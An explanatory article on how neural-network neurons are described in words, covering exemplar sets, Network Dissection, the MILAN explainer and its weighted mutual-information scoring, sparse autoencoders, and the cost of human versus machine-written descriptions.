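# Describing neurons in neural networks: explainer models trained on human labels, and ways to need fewer labels

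## What a neuron description is and where human work enters

A neural network computes its output through layers of small units called neurons. Training sets how these units behave, so nobody knows beforehand what any one of them responds to. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to find out. One of their older methods is to describe in words what activates each neuron. This neuron description can be a single word such as "dog", a phrase or a whole sentence.

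People can write such descriptions, and did for years, but the number of neurons makes it impractical to describe them all this way. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) counts 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2, which was already small by then. Researchers have therefore tried having people describe a sample of neurons, then training a second model, the explainer, on those descriptions so that it can describe the rest. The network under study is called the target model.

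### Activations and exemplar sets

For every input, each neuron produces a number, called its activation. The neuron "fires" when this number is high. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images before about 2020, a neuron applies the same calculation to a patch of limited size at every position in the image. One image therefore yields a grid of activations, which shows where and how strongly the neuron fired. In a language model, a neuron produces one activation for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

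*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) begins with a neuron in a network that sorts photographs by type of scene. The neuron fires on patches of grass near animals but not on other grass, although nothing in the network's task called for a detector for this. Such unexpected detectors are common. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a unit in another scene classifier that locates airplanes, although the training data had no airplane label, only scene names such as "airfield" and "hangar".

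To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers collect its exemplar set, the inputs on which it is most active. Hernandez and colleagues define it as

$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, $X$ is the set of all possible inputs (here, all image patches of the size that the neuron takes in) and $\eta_i$ is a threshold. Nobody can list every possible image patch, so in practice the procedure is more modest. The researchers run a large collection of images through the target model, record the neuron's activations, keep the 15 images that produced the highest ones, and highlight in each image the region where the activation passes the threshold. Hernandez and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. For the grass neuron this gives a sheet of photographs with patches of grass lit up and animals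 close by.

The procedure for text is much the same. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), OpenAI ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 and used the top 20 for each neuron. Atkinson and Feucht also point out that any method based on activations has to start from some chosen dataset. That choice affects the descriptions. If the image collection had contained no animals, the grass neuron would have had different exemplars, and an honest observer would have described it differently.

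### What a description claims

Strictly, a description states only what the highlighted regions in the exemplar set have in common. Most readers also take it to mean that the neuron fires when that property is present and stays inactive when it is absent. For the grass neuron, the first reading is true and the second is false. Every highlighted region shows grass, but "grass" is a bad description of the neuron because the neuron doesn't fire on plain grass. The exemplar set can't reveal this mistake because it contains only inputs on which the neuron fired. A careful observer might notice the animals and guess that they matter, but would need to test that guess on other images.

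Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, ran tests of this kind on a family of neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The strongest exemplars were curves in the expected orientation, and images that made the neurons fire moderately showed less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. The researchers then made artificial curves and straight lines, rotated real images until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour started, and examined the weights that feed into the neurons. The exemplars are one of the seven lines of evidence they count. One-sentence descriptions are normally tested far less thoroughly, and testing every neuron in a network this way would take an enormous amount of work.

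A description can correctly state which inputs activate a neuron without explaining what the neuron does inside the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might help the model start the next word with a capital letter or count sentences. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the same objection to matching neurons with concepts, since a match does not show whether removing the neuron would change how the network handles the concept. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) doubt that single neurons are the right thing to describe, because the important structure may be spread over many of them.

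These objections limit what one can conclude from a description, but descriptions can still be useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the name of the class written in a corner. On test pictures with a random class name in the corner, its accuracy was 58.8%. They then found the neurons whose descriptions mentioned text, words or letters, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Descriptions built from exemplars alone were therefore good enough to find neurons that contributed to the fault. Hernandez and colleagues still call their descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

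### Three kinds of human work

People have done three different jobs in this research, and much of the confusion about whether a method is "automatic" comes from failing to distinguish them. They have marked concepts in data, for instance by outlining every lamp in a set of photographs and labelling it "lamp". They have also written descriptions of neurons, and judged descriptions written by other people or by machines.

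In the earliest work, people both wrote the descriptions and judged how well they fitted. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, the 60 image regions that most strongly activated a unit. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. The researchers did not provide a dictionary of terms because it might have hidden interesting properties. They also included three images that did not activate the unit, which workers had to reject before they could submit the task. The share of images that fitted the theme measured how consistently the unit responded to it. About 60% of units in each layer scored above 75%.

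Specialists also continued to inspect neurons themselves, and Olah and colleagues describe thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. But the effort grows with every neuron added. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues looked up a label for each neuron instead of writing a description. They merged several image collections in which people had already marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. They then tested each neuron against 1,197 concepts and gave it the label whose marked regions best overlapped the regions where it fired. Once the marked images exist, labelling the neurons of a new network takes no further human work.

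People also checked the automatic labels. Raters saw 15 images with highlighted patches and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the patches. For the units in the highest layer that people had been able to interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group accepted 91% of the labels that people had written for the same units. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed that gap to their list of concepts, which had too few colours and textures.

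The list of concepts is the method's weak point. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron that matches an understandable concept will score badly if the data lacks that concept. The method may also choose a related concept instead. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" that a human annotator had called "horizontal lines". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that even in the network with the best results, only a small fraction of units met the threshold for matching any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Any list of this kind would struggle with the grass neuron, because it may include grass and every animal but not grass near animals. Its makers would have had to think of that combination before they knew that a neuron detected it.

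### Training a second model

For this reason, Hernandez and colleagues returned to free-form descriptions, but had a model write most of them. They had people describe about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, with three people per neuron, and used the descriptions to train an explainer, MILAN, which searches for the phrase that is most informative about a given exemplar set. People describe the sample only once. The explainer can then take the exemplar set of any other neuron, including one in a network built later, and produce the kind of phrase they might have written.

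Hernandez and colleagues needed descriptions of neurons as training data, and at the time people were the only source of them. A cheaper off-the-shelf image captioner was unsuitable because captioners learn from datasets that describe one whole picture at a time. Describing a neuron means identifying what a set of highlighted regions from different pictures has in common, which may be an edge or a spatial relation that no ordinary caption mentions.

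The plan assumes that what people noticed in the sampled neurons carries over to neurons nobody has looked at. This assumption can fail. For example, one neuron in the 2022 work responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. The explainer is also limited by its training labels, because the people who wrote them saw only exemplars. If they tended to write "grass" where "grass near animals" was right, the explainer would learn to do the same.

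*Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) lists MILAN among the methods that describe neurons without human input. MILAN needs no human input when it is used, but building it took nearly 60,000 human descriptions. It is worth asking of every later scheme which of the three jobs it removes, and whether it removes that job entirely or only moves it to an earlier stage.

Some methods reduce the human work of marking concepts in images. Bau, Zhu and colleagues used a segmentation model, which outlines and names the objects in a picture, instead of people to mark the concepts. Khan and colleagues observe that the segmentation model itself had to be trained on densely labelled images, so the human work moved to an earlier stage. CLIP-Dissect (2022) needs no marked images. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text together, to estimate how well a word fits an image, though someone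 still has to supply the list of candidate words.

Other methods reduce the need for people to write descriptions. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 from its exemplars, with no human descriptions to train on. OpenAI also automated most of the judging. GPT-4, acting as a simulator, predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. People still checked the scoring, and Atkinson and Feucht report that human raters preferred the descriptions that scored well. They also cover MAIA, a later system in which a model generates and edits images and tests its own guesses about a neuron, much as Olah and colleagues did by hand for curves. Training explainers on machine-written descriptions removes human writing from the training data, at least in its direct form. Explainers that read activations directly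 are meant to work with few written descriptions. Judging has proved the hardest task to automate, since a score computed by one model for another model's text needs some outside check.

### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

One phrase covers the grass neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they checked that it was not responding to some subtle resemblance between cats and cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone describing such a neuron in one sentence can list its meanings, write something vague, or pick one meaning and be wrong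 about the others. A small exemplar set makes this worse, because the strongest activations may all come from one of the meanings.

Why neurons behave like this is not settled. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes a common hypothesis called superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a particular weighted combination of neurons. Even if this is true, single neurons need not be arbitrary. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with random combinations of them, without changing the network's performance, the number of distinct concepts they could match fell by 80%. Neurons are therefore much better units than random directions, though some other directions may be better still.

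A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for these. It is a second, fairly simple network that learns to rewrite the target model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i g_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations of all the neurons in a layer, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, $g_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large values of $g_i$, and the second penalty pushes most of the $g_i$ to zero on any given input. The directions are called features. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation for every input, so it also has an exemplar set, and a person or an explainer can describe it in the same way.

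Features tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but there are many more of them. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, mostly studying a set of 4,096. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The May 2026 version of the paper lists 34 million features for the largest autoencoder, all from a single point in the middle of the model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* calls it infeasible for people to interpret so many features one by one. People described 20,000 neurons for MILAN, which is less than 0.1% of the number of features in that autoencoder.

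## Collecting human descriptions and training an explainer on them

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), an explainer by Hernandez and colleagues, is the standard example of this approach. It consists of two models, both trained on human descriptions of neurons. One takes a neuron's exemplar set as input and estimates how likely a person would be to describe that neuron with a particular phrase. The other uses no images and estimates how likely people are to use that phrase for neurons in general. MILAN compares the two estimates to choose a description.

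### Choosing the neurons

The neurons came from seven networks, which Hernandez and colleagues call seed models:

| Network | What it does | Training images | Layers sampled | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | classifies images | ImageNet | 5 convolutional layers | 1,152 |
| AlexNet | classifies images | Places365 | 5 convolutional layers | 1,376 |
| ResNet152 | classifies images | ImageNet | first layer and 4 later stages | 3,904 |
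| ResNet152 | classifies images | Places365 | first layer and 4 later stages | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | generates images | ImageNet | 6 stages | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | generates images | Places365 | 6 stages | 4,992 |
| DINO | learns from images without labels | ImageNet | first 100 neurons in each of 12 layers | 1,200 |

ImageNet's photographs centre on objects, and those in Places365 centre on scenes. DINO is a vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional networks in the other rows. The rows total 20,272 neurons. The project page for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives 17,000 neurons and nearly 60,000 descriptions. At three descriptions per neuron, 17,000 neurons would have only 51,000 descriptions, so the figure of about 20,000 neurons is more likely to be right.

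The researchers asked people to describe the exemplar sets of real neurons, rather than image regions chosen at random, so that the training data would resemble what the explainer would be given later. Neurons respond to regions that few people would think of choosing, such as the lower half of a face or the ceiling of a bus.

The choice of layers also matters, because people describe neurons in early and late layers with different words. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives make up 24.3% of the words in descriptions of first-layer neurons and only 10.2% in the fifth layer, while the share of nouns rises from 37.5% to 46.0%. Neurons near the input respond to colours and simple patterns, and later ones more often to objects. BigGAN shows the reverse order, since a generator's last layers are closest to the image. An explainer trained only on the late layers of classifiers would have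 few examples of the words it needs to describe the early ones.

Similar reasoning supports including several kinds of network, and MILAN's descriptions did usually match people's less well on kinds of network missing from its training data. But most of the neurons in the sample come from two networks, BigGAN (43%) and ResNet152 (39%), while 6% come from DINO, the only transformer. Anyone repeating the work today to describe transformers would probably want a different mix.

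### What the annotators saw and wrote

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the descriptions. They saw one neuron at a time, represented by its 15 exemplar images with the active regions highlighted. Their instructions read, "In one sentence, summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images." According to the form, the regions might all show the same thing or several different things, and the answer must not mention highlighted regions. This last rule was presumably meant to keep the phrase out of the training data so that the explainer wouldn't learn to repeat it.

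Allowing several things in one answer has a larger effect on the data. A worker who sees a polysemantic neuron can write "plaid shirts and trees" without searching for a resemblance that may not exist. But a worker can also stop at a list when the regions do have something in common. For one ResNet152 neuron, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The second worker found a property that would explain the other two answers, while someone who had only the third answer would think the neuron detects snakes.

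This example is a good reason to ask more than one person. The explainer also has to learn how likely people are to use various phrases for an exemplar set, so the differences between workers are part of what it should learn. Having several descriptions also lets researchers measure how much people agree, and in this case they didn't agree much. But every additional description of the same neuron takes effort that could have gone to a new one. With 60,000 descriptions, the researchers could have covered 60,000 neurons once each, and individual mistakes might have averaged out over many similar neurons. The published experiments don't compare the two plans.

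To take part, workers needed at least 100 approved tasks on the platform and an acceptance rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a short test, choosing the best description for each of two neurons hand-picked by the researchers from VGG-16, a network outside the dataset. The test removes people who don't understand the task, but it can't do much to stop someone who does from rushing through descriptions that pay eight cents each.

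The most disputed choice in this protocol is showing workers only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, object that these extreme cases may not represent the neuron's overall behaviour. If researchers then grade an explainer against the human descriptions, they mainly measure whether it fits the same few images. Researchers could show weakly activating images as well. Kopf and colleagues mention a human study of another description method, FALCON, in which people saw both kinds of image before choosing between descriptions. For the grass neuron, which fires on grass near animals, workers would have seen from a plain lawn among the weak images that grass alone is not enough to activate it strongly.

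The alternative takes more effort, because workers have to study more images and identify a contrast as well as a common theme. The explainer would also have to read both sets. Hernandez and colleagues support the simpler protocol by citing earlier studies that used the strongest exemplars to find neurons that can trigger a particular class prediction, or to find ways to fool a network. These results show that the strongest exemplars are useful, but a description based on them may still be too broad.

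The workers wrote free text, whereas earlier automatic methods had used a fixed list of concepts. Compositional Explanations, an intermediate option that Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, joins concepts from a list with "and", "or" and "not". This allows many more labels, but the operators cannot express "near". Free text can, and it also let MILAN label a neuron "splashes of water", which had no clear equivalent in the lists.

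Free descriptions are harder to compare, though. Two labels from a fixed list are either the same or different, but with free text, somebody has to decide how similar "brown snakes" is to "long, thin objects". Kopf and colleagues observe that free descriptions have no generally accepted measure of quality, and that each method's developers have used their own.

### A captioner that reads fifteen masked images

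The first of MILAN's two models is an image captioner with a changed input. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) describes the original captioner, which takes a single image. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier provides a feature vector for each location in the image. An LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, then generates the caption word by word. Before each word, an attention mechanism weights the vectors so that the LSTM can draw mainly on the part of the image relevant to that word.

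Hernandez and colleagues could reuse this design but not the usual training data, because each caption in it describes one whole picture. Many of those captions are also alike. *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports that the sentence "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" occurs 160 times in the training set of COCO, a common captioning dataset. Earlier researchers had tried an off-the-shelf captioner on the similar problem of naming the common theme of a cluster of images, and it missed low-level visual similarities.

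The LSTM does not depend on where its feature vectors come from, so the researchers left it alone and changed how the vectors are made. Each vector now stands for one whole exemplar image instead of one location, and attention therefore chooses among the 15 images. The vector for image $x_j$ is

$$v_j = \big[\,\text{pool}(m_j, g_1(x_j))\,;\ \dots\ ;\ \text{pool}(m_j, g_L(x_j))\,\big]$$

where $m_j$ is the mask that marks the active region, $g_\ell(x_j)$ is the output of layer $\ell$ of the classifier that reads the images, and the semicolons mean that the results are joined end to end.

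The pooling works as follows. A layer's output is a stack of grids, called channels, each of which records how strongly some property is present at each position. The mask shrinks to the size of the grid, each cell of the grid is multiplied by the corresponding cell of the mask, and the products are added up:

$$\text{pool}_c(m_j, g_\ell(x_j)) = \sum_{p} \tilde{m}_j(p)\; g_{\ell,c}(x_j)(p)$$

Here $c$ is the channel, $p$ runs over the positions in the grid and $\tilde{m}_j$ is the shrunken mask. Each channel gives a single number, to which positions outside the active region contribute little or nothing.

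The original captioner used only the last convolutional layer, which represents objects well but fine visual detail poorly. Hernandez and colleagues took features from the first layer and four later stages, so that the LSTM would have evidence for phrases like "red objects" as well as "dog noses". They also wanted the LSTM to attend mostly, but not entirely, to the masked region. The deeper layers make this possible because each position in them depends on a large part of the image. In principle, features from a masked patch of grass can therefore contain some information about the cow next to it.

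The images are processed by a ResNet101 classifier that is separate from the target model. It was trained on ImageNet, and its weights stay fixed. MILAN uses no information about the target model except which images and regions activate the neuron, so one explainer can describe neurons in networks of very different designs. For the same reason, two neurons with the same exemplar set get the same description, even if they behave differently on every other image.

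For training, the captioner receives an exemplar set and learns to predict each next word of a description that a worker wrote for it. Someone repeating the work would need these settings:

- The LSTM has a single cell with a hidden state of 512 numbers, represents each word by 128 numbers and writes at most 15 words or punctuation marks.
- Training uses the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, in batches of 64. Dropout sets half of the hidden state to zero at random before each prediction, to reduce overfitting. A penalty kept from the original captioner discourages the model from ignoring some of the images.
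- A tenth of the training data serves as a validation set. Training ends when the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences the output shares with the human text, has not improved on this set for four passes through the data, or after 100 passes.

The second, simpler model is a two-layer LSTM with the same word-embedding and hidden sizes as the first. It is trained only on the text of the descriptions, so it learns how people describe neurons in general, including which phrases they use often.

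### Scoring a description

The captioner estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ for exemplar set $E$. Hernandez and colleagues found that people's descriptions are often accurate but too general. For example, people described one AlexNet neuron as responding to "text", when it responded specifically to text on screens. Choosing the description with the highest $p(d \mid E)$ would therefore tend to give an equally general one.

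Captioning models add to this problem. Wang and colleagues paired the five most frequent captions in COCO with pictures that lacked an object the caption named. For 73% of the pictures, a captioner gave at least one of these wrong captions a higher probability than at least one of the human captions for the same picture. The model had learned which sentences are common, and this could outweigh what was in the picture.

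MILAN corrects for this with the second model's estimate, $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use $d$ for any neuron. The difference

$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

is the pointwise mutual information of the description and the exemplar set. It is high when people are much more likely to use the phrase for this exemplar set than for neurons in general. A phrase that fits almost everything gains little from fitting this set too.

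Used alone, however, this score favours badly formed text. Ordinary words such as "the" are frequent everywhere, so subtracting $\log p(d)$ penalises a phrase for containing them. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, had met the same difficulty when they tried to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" to everything. The subtraction penalised fluent sentences along with dull ones, and some ungrammatical sentences slipped through because the first term had not marked them down enough. The remedy is to subtract only part of the second term:

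$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.2$ in all their experiments.

The following example uses invented numbers to show the effect of the weight $\lambda$. Suppose the exemplar set belongs to the grass neuron and MILAN has three candidate phrases, one of them ungrammatical. The last three columns give the scores for different values of $\lambda$.

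| Candidate | $\log p(d \mid E)$ | $\log p(d)$ | $\lambda = 0$ (captioner alone) | $\lambda = 1$ (plain mutual information) | $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | −2.0 | −2.5 | **−2.0** | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| grass around animals | −2.6 | −8.0 | −2.6 | 5.4 | **−1.0** |
| around grass the animals | −12.0 | −20.0 | −12.0 | **8.0** | −8.0 |

The captioner alone ranks "animals" first, but people use that word for many neurons. Seeing this exemplar set raises the probability of "animals" from about 8% to 14%, while "grass around animals" rises from 0.03% to 7%, a far larger relative increase. Plain mutual information captures this difference, but it gives the garbled phrase an even higher score, because hardly anyone would write that phrase about any neuron, which makes $-\log p(d)$ very large. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the weighted scores are $-2.0 + 0.5 = -1.5$ for "animals" and $-2.6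 + 1.6 = -1.0$ for "grass around animals", so the specific phrase wins. With these numbers, it would win for any $\lambda$ between about 0.11 and 0.78.

The weighted score has another reading, which Li and colleagues derived for their chatbots. Using Bayes' theorem, one can rewrite it as

$$\text{wpmi}(d) = (1-\lambda)\log p(d \mid E) + \lambda \log p(E \mid d) - \lambda \log p(E)$$

The last term is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect which phrase is chosen. The first term measures how naturally a person would use the phrase to describe this exemplar set, and the second measures how well the phrase distinguishes the set from others. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the first term gets four fifths of the weight.

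The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the models. When Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 on three captioners, the best was 0.1 or 0.2 with an LSTM as the second model. With a second model that only counted single words, the best value ranged from 0.3 to 1.0 for two of the captioners. MILAN also uses an LSTM, so 0.2 is a reasonable setting, although the best value for photograph captions may not be the best for neurons.

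### Searching for candidates

MILAN can't score every possible phrase, so it uses beam search to get 50 candidates from the captioner. Beam search builds phrases one word at a time and keeps only the 50 most probable unfinished phrases at each step. MILAN then ranks the final 50 by the weighted score.

This restriction is a second protection against garbled text. Phrases to which a captioner assigns high probability are usually grammatical, so the ungrammatical one in the example would be unlikely to reach the list. Li and colleagues point out that the best phrase overall may not be on the list, and that reranking achieves little if the candidates are all minor variations of each other. If the captioner had dropped "grass around animals" at an early step, no value of $\lambda$ could have brought it back. Li and colleagues kept 200 candidates at each step for this reason, while Wang and colleagues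 ranked only the top 10.

The correction helped on each of four networks left out of training, where the weighted score gave descriptions closer to the human ones than the captioner's first choice did. The gain varied, and on one network it was only 0.01 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are.

MILAN's descriptions are still plainer than people's. For neurons left out of training, they average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 different words, while the annotators' descriptions average 4.5 words and use 4,600. When MILAN's description is more specific than the human one, it can be wrong. For example, MILAN described a neuron as "grass" when a person had described it as "green animals and plants". Some garbled text also remains, such as the description "sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", which breaks off at the length limit.

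### Using the descriptions to remove text neurons

Image classifiers sometimes rely on writing in a picture, and can mistake an apple with the word "iPod" on it for an iPod. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions for the repair mentioned earlier, in which deleting 13 text neurons made a classifier less easily misled by class names in the corners of pictures. The classifier was a ResNet18 trained on ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 images each. Misleading names in the test images lowered its accuracy from 69.9% to 58.8%.

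MILAN described 1,024 of the classifier's neurons, and 300 of the descriptions mentioned writing. Removing all 300 neurons could have badly damaged the classifier, because a neuron that responds to text may also have a useful function. The researchers therefore removed each text neuron individually, measured how much accuracy fell on validation images without misleading names, and restored it. Then they deleted the neurons permanently, one by one, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. After 13 deletions, the classifier had gained 4.9 points, which closed a little under half of the gap.

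Deleting unimportant neurons could improve accuracy regardless of what they respond to, so the researchers also ranked all the neurons in the same way without looking at the descriptions. Deleting neurons in that order improved accuracy by less than one point, so the descriptions contributed something to the gain.

The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose to stop at 13 neurons by looking at the misleading test images, which someone repairing a real classifier would not have. Had they used the validation images instead, they would have deleted 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points. The task is also easy for an explainer, since the description only needs to include "text" or a similar word. MILAN's scoring tries to avoid general labels, such as "text" for a neuron that responds to text on screens, but that label would have worked just as well here.

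## What human descriptions cost in money, time and coverage

The human descriptions used to train MILAN were cheap. According to *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, workers earned $0.08 per description and took about 30 seconds to write each one, which works out to $9.60 an hour. Each neuron had three descriptions, for a total of $0.24 and 90 seconds of work. At these rates, the full set of about 60,000 descriptions, called MILANNOTATIONS, cost roughly $4,800 in pay and took about 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person.

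These totals leave out the platform's fees and the researchers' time. They also assume that the 30-second figure from early trials held for the rest of the work. Workers had up to an hour for each task. If they took a minute on average, the bill would be the same, but their pay works out to only $4.80 an hour.

### Scaling up to a language model

An expert who can revise takes much longer. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) timed an expert describing neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They first had four experts describe several neurons, then chose the one whose descriptions consistently scored highest, a co-author of the paper. The expert took 6 hours to describe 100 neurons, or 3.6 minutes each. The expert could test a description with a simulator and try again, and wrote an average of 3.01 descriptions per neuron.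 That works out to about 72 seconds per description, a little over twice as long as a crowd worker took to write a single sentence.

The model has 458,752 neurons in its MLP layers, the part of a transformer that contains neurons in the usual sense. Their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two extremes often need different descriptions. One neuron's activation is most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest and most positive on phrases such as "east coast". The expert described only one extreme of each neuron, so describing both for the whole model would take twice as long.

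Sparse autoencoders add many more features to describe. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 of them in *Llama Scope* on the base version of the same model, with about 32,000 or 131,000 features each. Using one of the larger autoencoders for each of the model's 32 layers gives about 4.2 million features (32 × 131,000). Feature activations are normally zero or positive, so there are no negative activations to describe.

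All the totals in this table are arithmetic. They assume $0.24 and 90 seconds for three crowd descriptions, and 3.6 minutes for the expert.

| What people would describe | Exemplar sets | Crowd pay | Crowd time | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's MLP neurons, one sign | 458,752 | $110,000 | 11,500 hours | 27,500 hours |
| Llama's MLP neurons, both signs | 917,504 | $220,000 | 22,900 hours | 55,100 hours |
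| Llama Scope features, one large autoencoder per layer | 4,194,304 | $1.0 million | 105,000 hours | 252,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the expert would need almost 14 years for one sign of the neurons and 126 years for the features. Choi and colleagues don't give a wage, but even at the crowd's $9.60 an hour, the 27,500 hours for the neurons would cost $264,000, and people with the right training usually earn far more.

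The crowd figures are probably too low, because they use a price for labelling images, and reading text usually takes longer than looking at a picture. The explainer in the Llama work received 10 to 20 excerpts at a time, typically of 65 tokens each, and the expert worked from the same excerpts. That is roughly 500 to 1,000 words, or two to four minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. At the crowd's hourly wage, the reading alone would cost $0.32 to $0.64 per description (arithmetic), four to eight times what MILAN's workers received.

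Annotators could save time by looking only at the highlighted words, but this would not be enough for some neurons. One Llama neuron has exemplars in English, Russian and Italian that share no topic, only the fragment "ab" or its Cyrillic equivalent inside longer words. Someone reading for meaning could spend a long time on this neuron and still get it wrong. Choi and colleagues did not test crowd annotators, so the actual cost of crowd descriptions for these neurons is unknown.

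### The price of machine descriptions

Choi and colleagues' automatic pipeline described both signs of all 458,752 neurons for $21,125. Of this, $15,951 paid for a language model to write the descriptions and $5,174 for the computing needed to score them. They put the cost at about $0.046 per neuron. With two signs per neuron, that works out to about $0.023 per finished description, roughly a tenth of the $0.24 for three crowd descriptions. The pipeline wrote 25 candidates for each exemplar set and kept the best one. Most of the text it processed was input, about 51 billion tokens compared with 0.6 billion of output.

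Their cost list leaves out fine-tuning the models that write and score the descriptions, and running the target model over a large text collection to find the exemplars, which human annotators would also need. It also leaves out researchers' time, as the MILAN figures do. These omissions make the automated method look somewhat cheaper than it was, but they would have to total about $200,000 to raise its cost to the crowd price for both signs.

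Machine descriptions can now cost much less. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to describe features from five text excerpts each and then sort related features into groups. A graph with about 585 features cost around $0.60, which works out to a tenth of a cent per feature. At that rate, describing the 4.2 million Llama Scope features would cost about $4,300, less than the workers' pay for MILANNOTATIONS, compared with about $97,000 at the 2024 pipeline's price. The difference comes partly from cheaper models and partly from the 2026 pipeline not writing and scoring 25 candidate descriptions for each feature.

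### Who calls human labels a bottleneck

Papers that propose an automatic method often begin with the drawbacks of human labelling, usually without figures. None of the four statements below comes with a measurement. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, write that relying on people makes existing methods hard to scale, though their own experiments used descriptions from five human observers for comparison. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) calls describing every neuron by hand "extremely labour intensive", and *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (2024) lists dependence on manual labour among the obstacles to explainability research. Khan and colleagues similarly say that marking concepts in images "may be expensive and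 time-consuming".

Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, give a figure for coverage but not for cost. They count 24,576 MLP neurons in a 12-layer vision transformer and say MILAN's annotators described only 1,200. They give this as 4%, although it is closer to 5%, and conclude that labelling every neuron is impractical.

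Three descriptions for each of the transformer's 24,576 neurons would have cost about $5,900 in pay (calculated), roughly $1,000 more than the whole MILANNOTATIONS dataset. The same annotators described every unit in AlexNet's five convolutional layers. The transformer's low coverage therefore reflects how the MILAN researchers chose to divide their effort, and is little evidence of how much people could have labelled.

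The claim is much better supported where someone has measured the work, as with the 3.6 minutes per neuron in the Llama study. Patel and colleagues cite earlier research on a related job, in which a researcher needs one to two hours to group the features in an attribution graph by hand. Such a graph shows which features contributed to a model's output on one prompt. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs automatically, which at that rate would have taken a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

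A university group can easily afford one dataset of human descriptions for vision models. The burden comes from repeating the work. Every new network has its own neurons, and people have to describe a new sample of them whenever the explainer doesn't transfer to the new network. Sammani and Deligiannis argue that explainers transfer poorly. If they are right, labelling only a sample loses much of its benefit. Moving from images to text requires new descriptions in any case, and annotators who can read the text.

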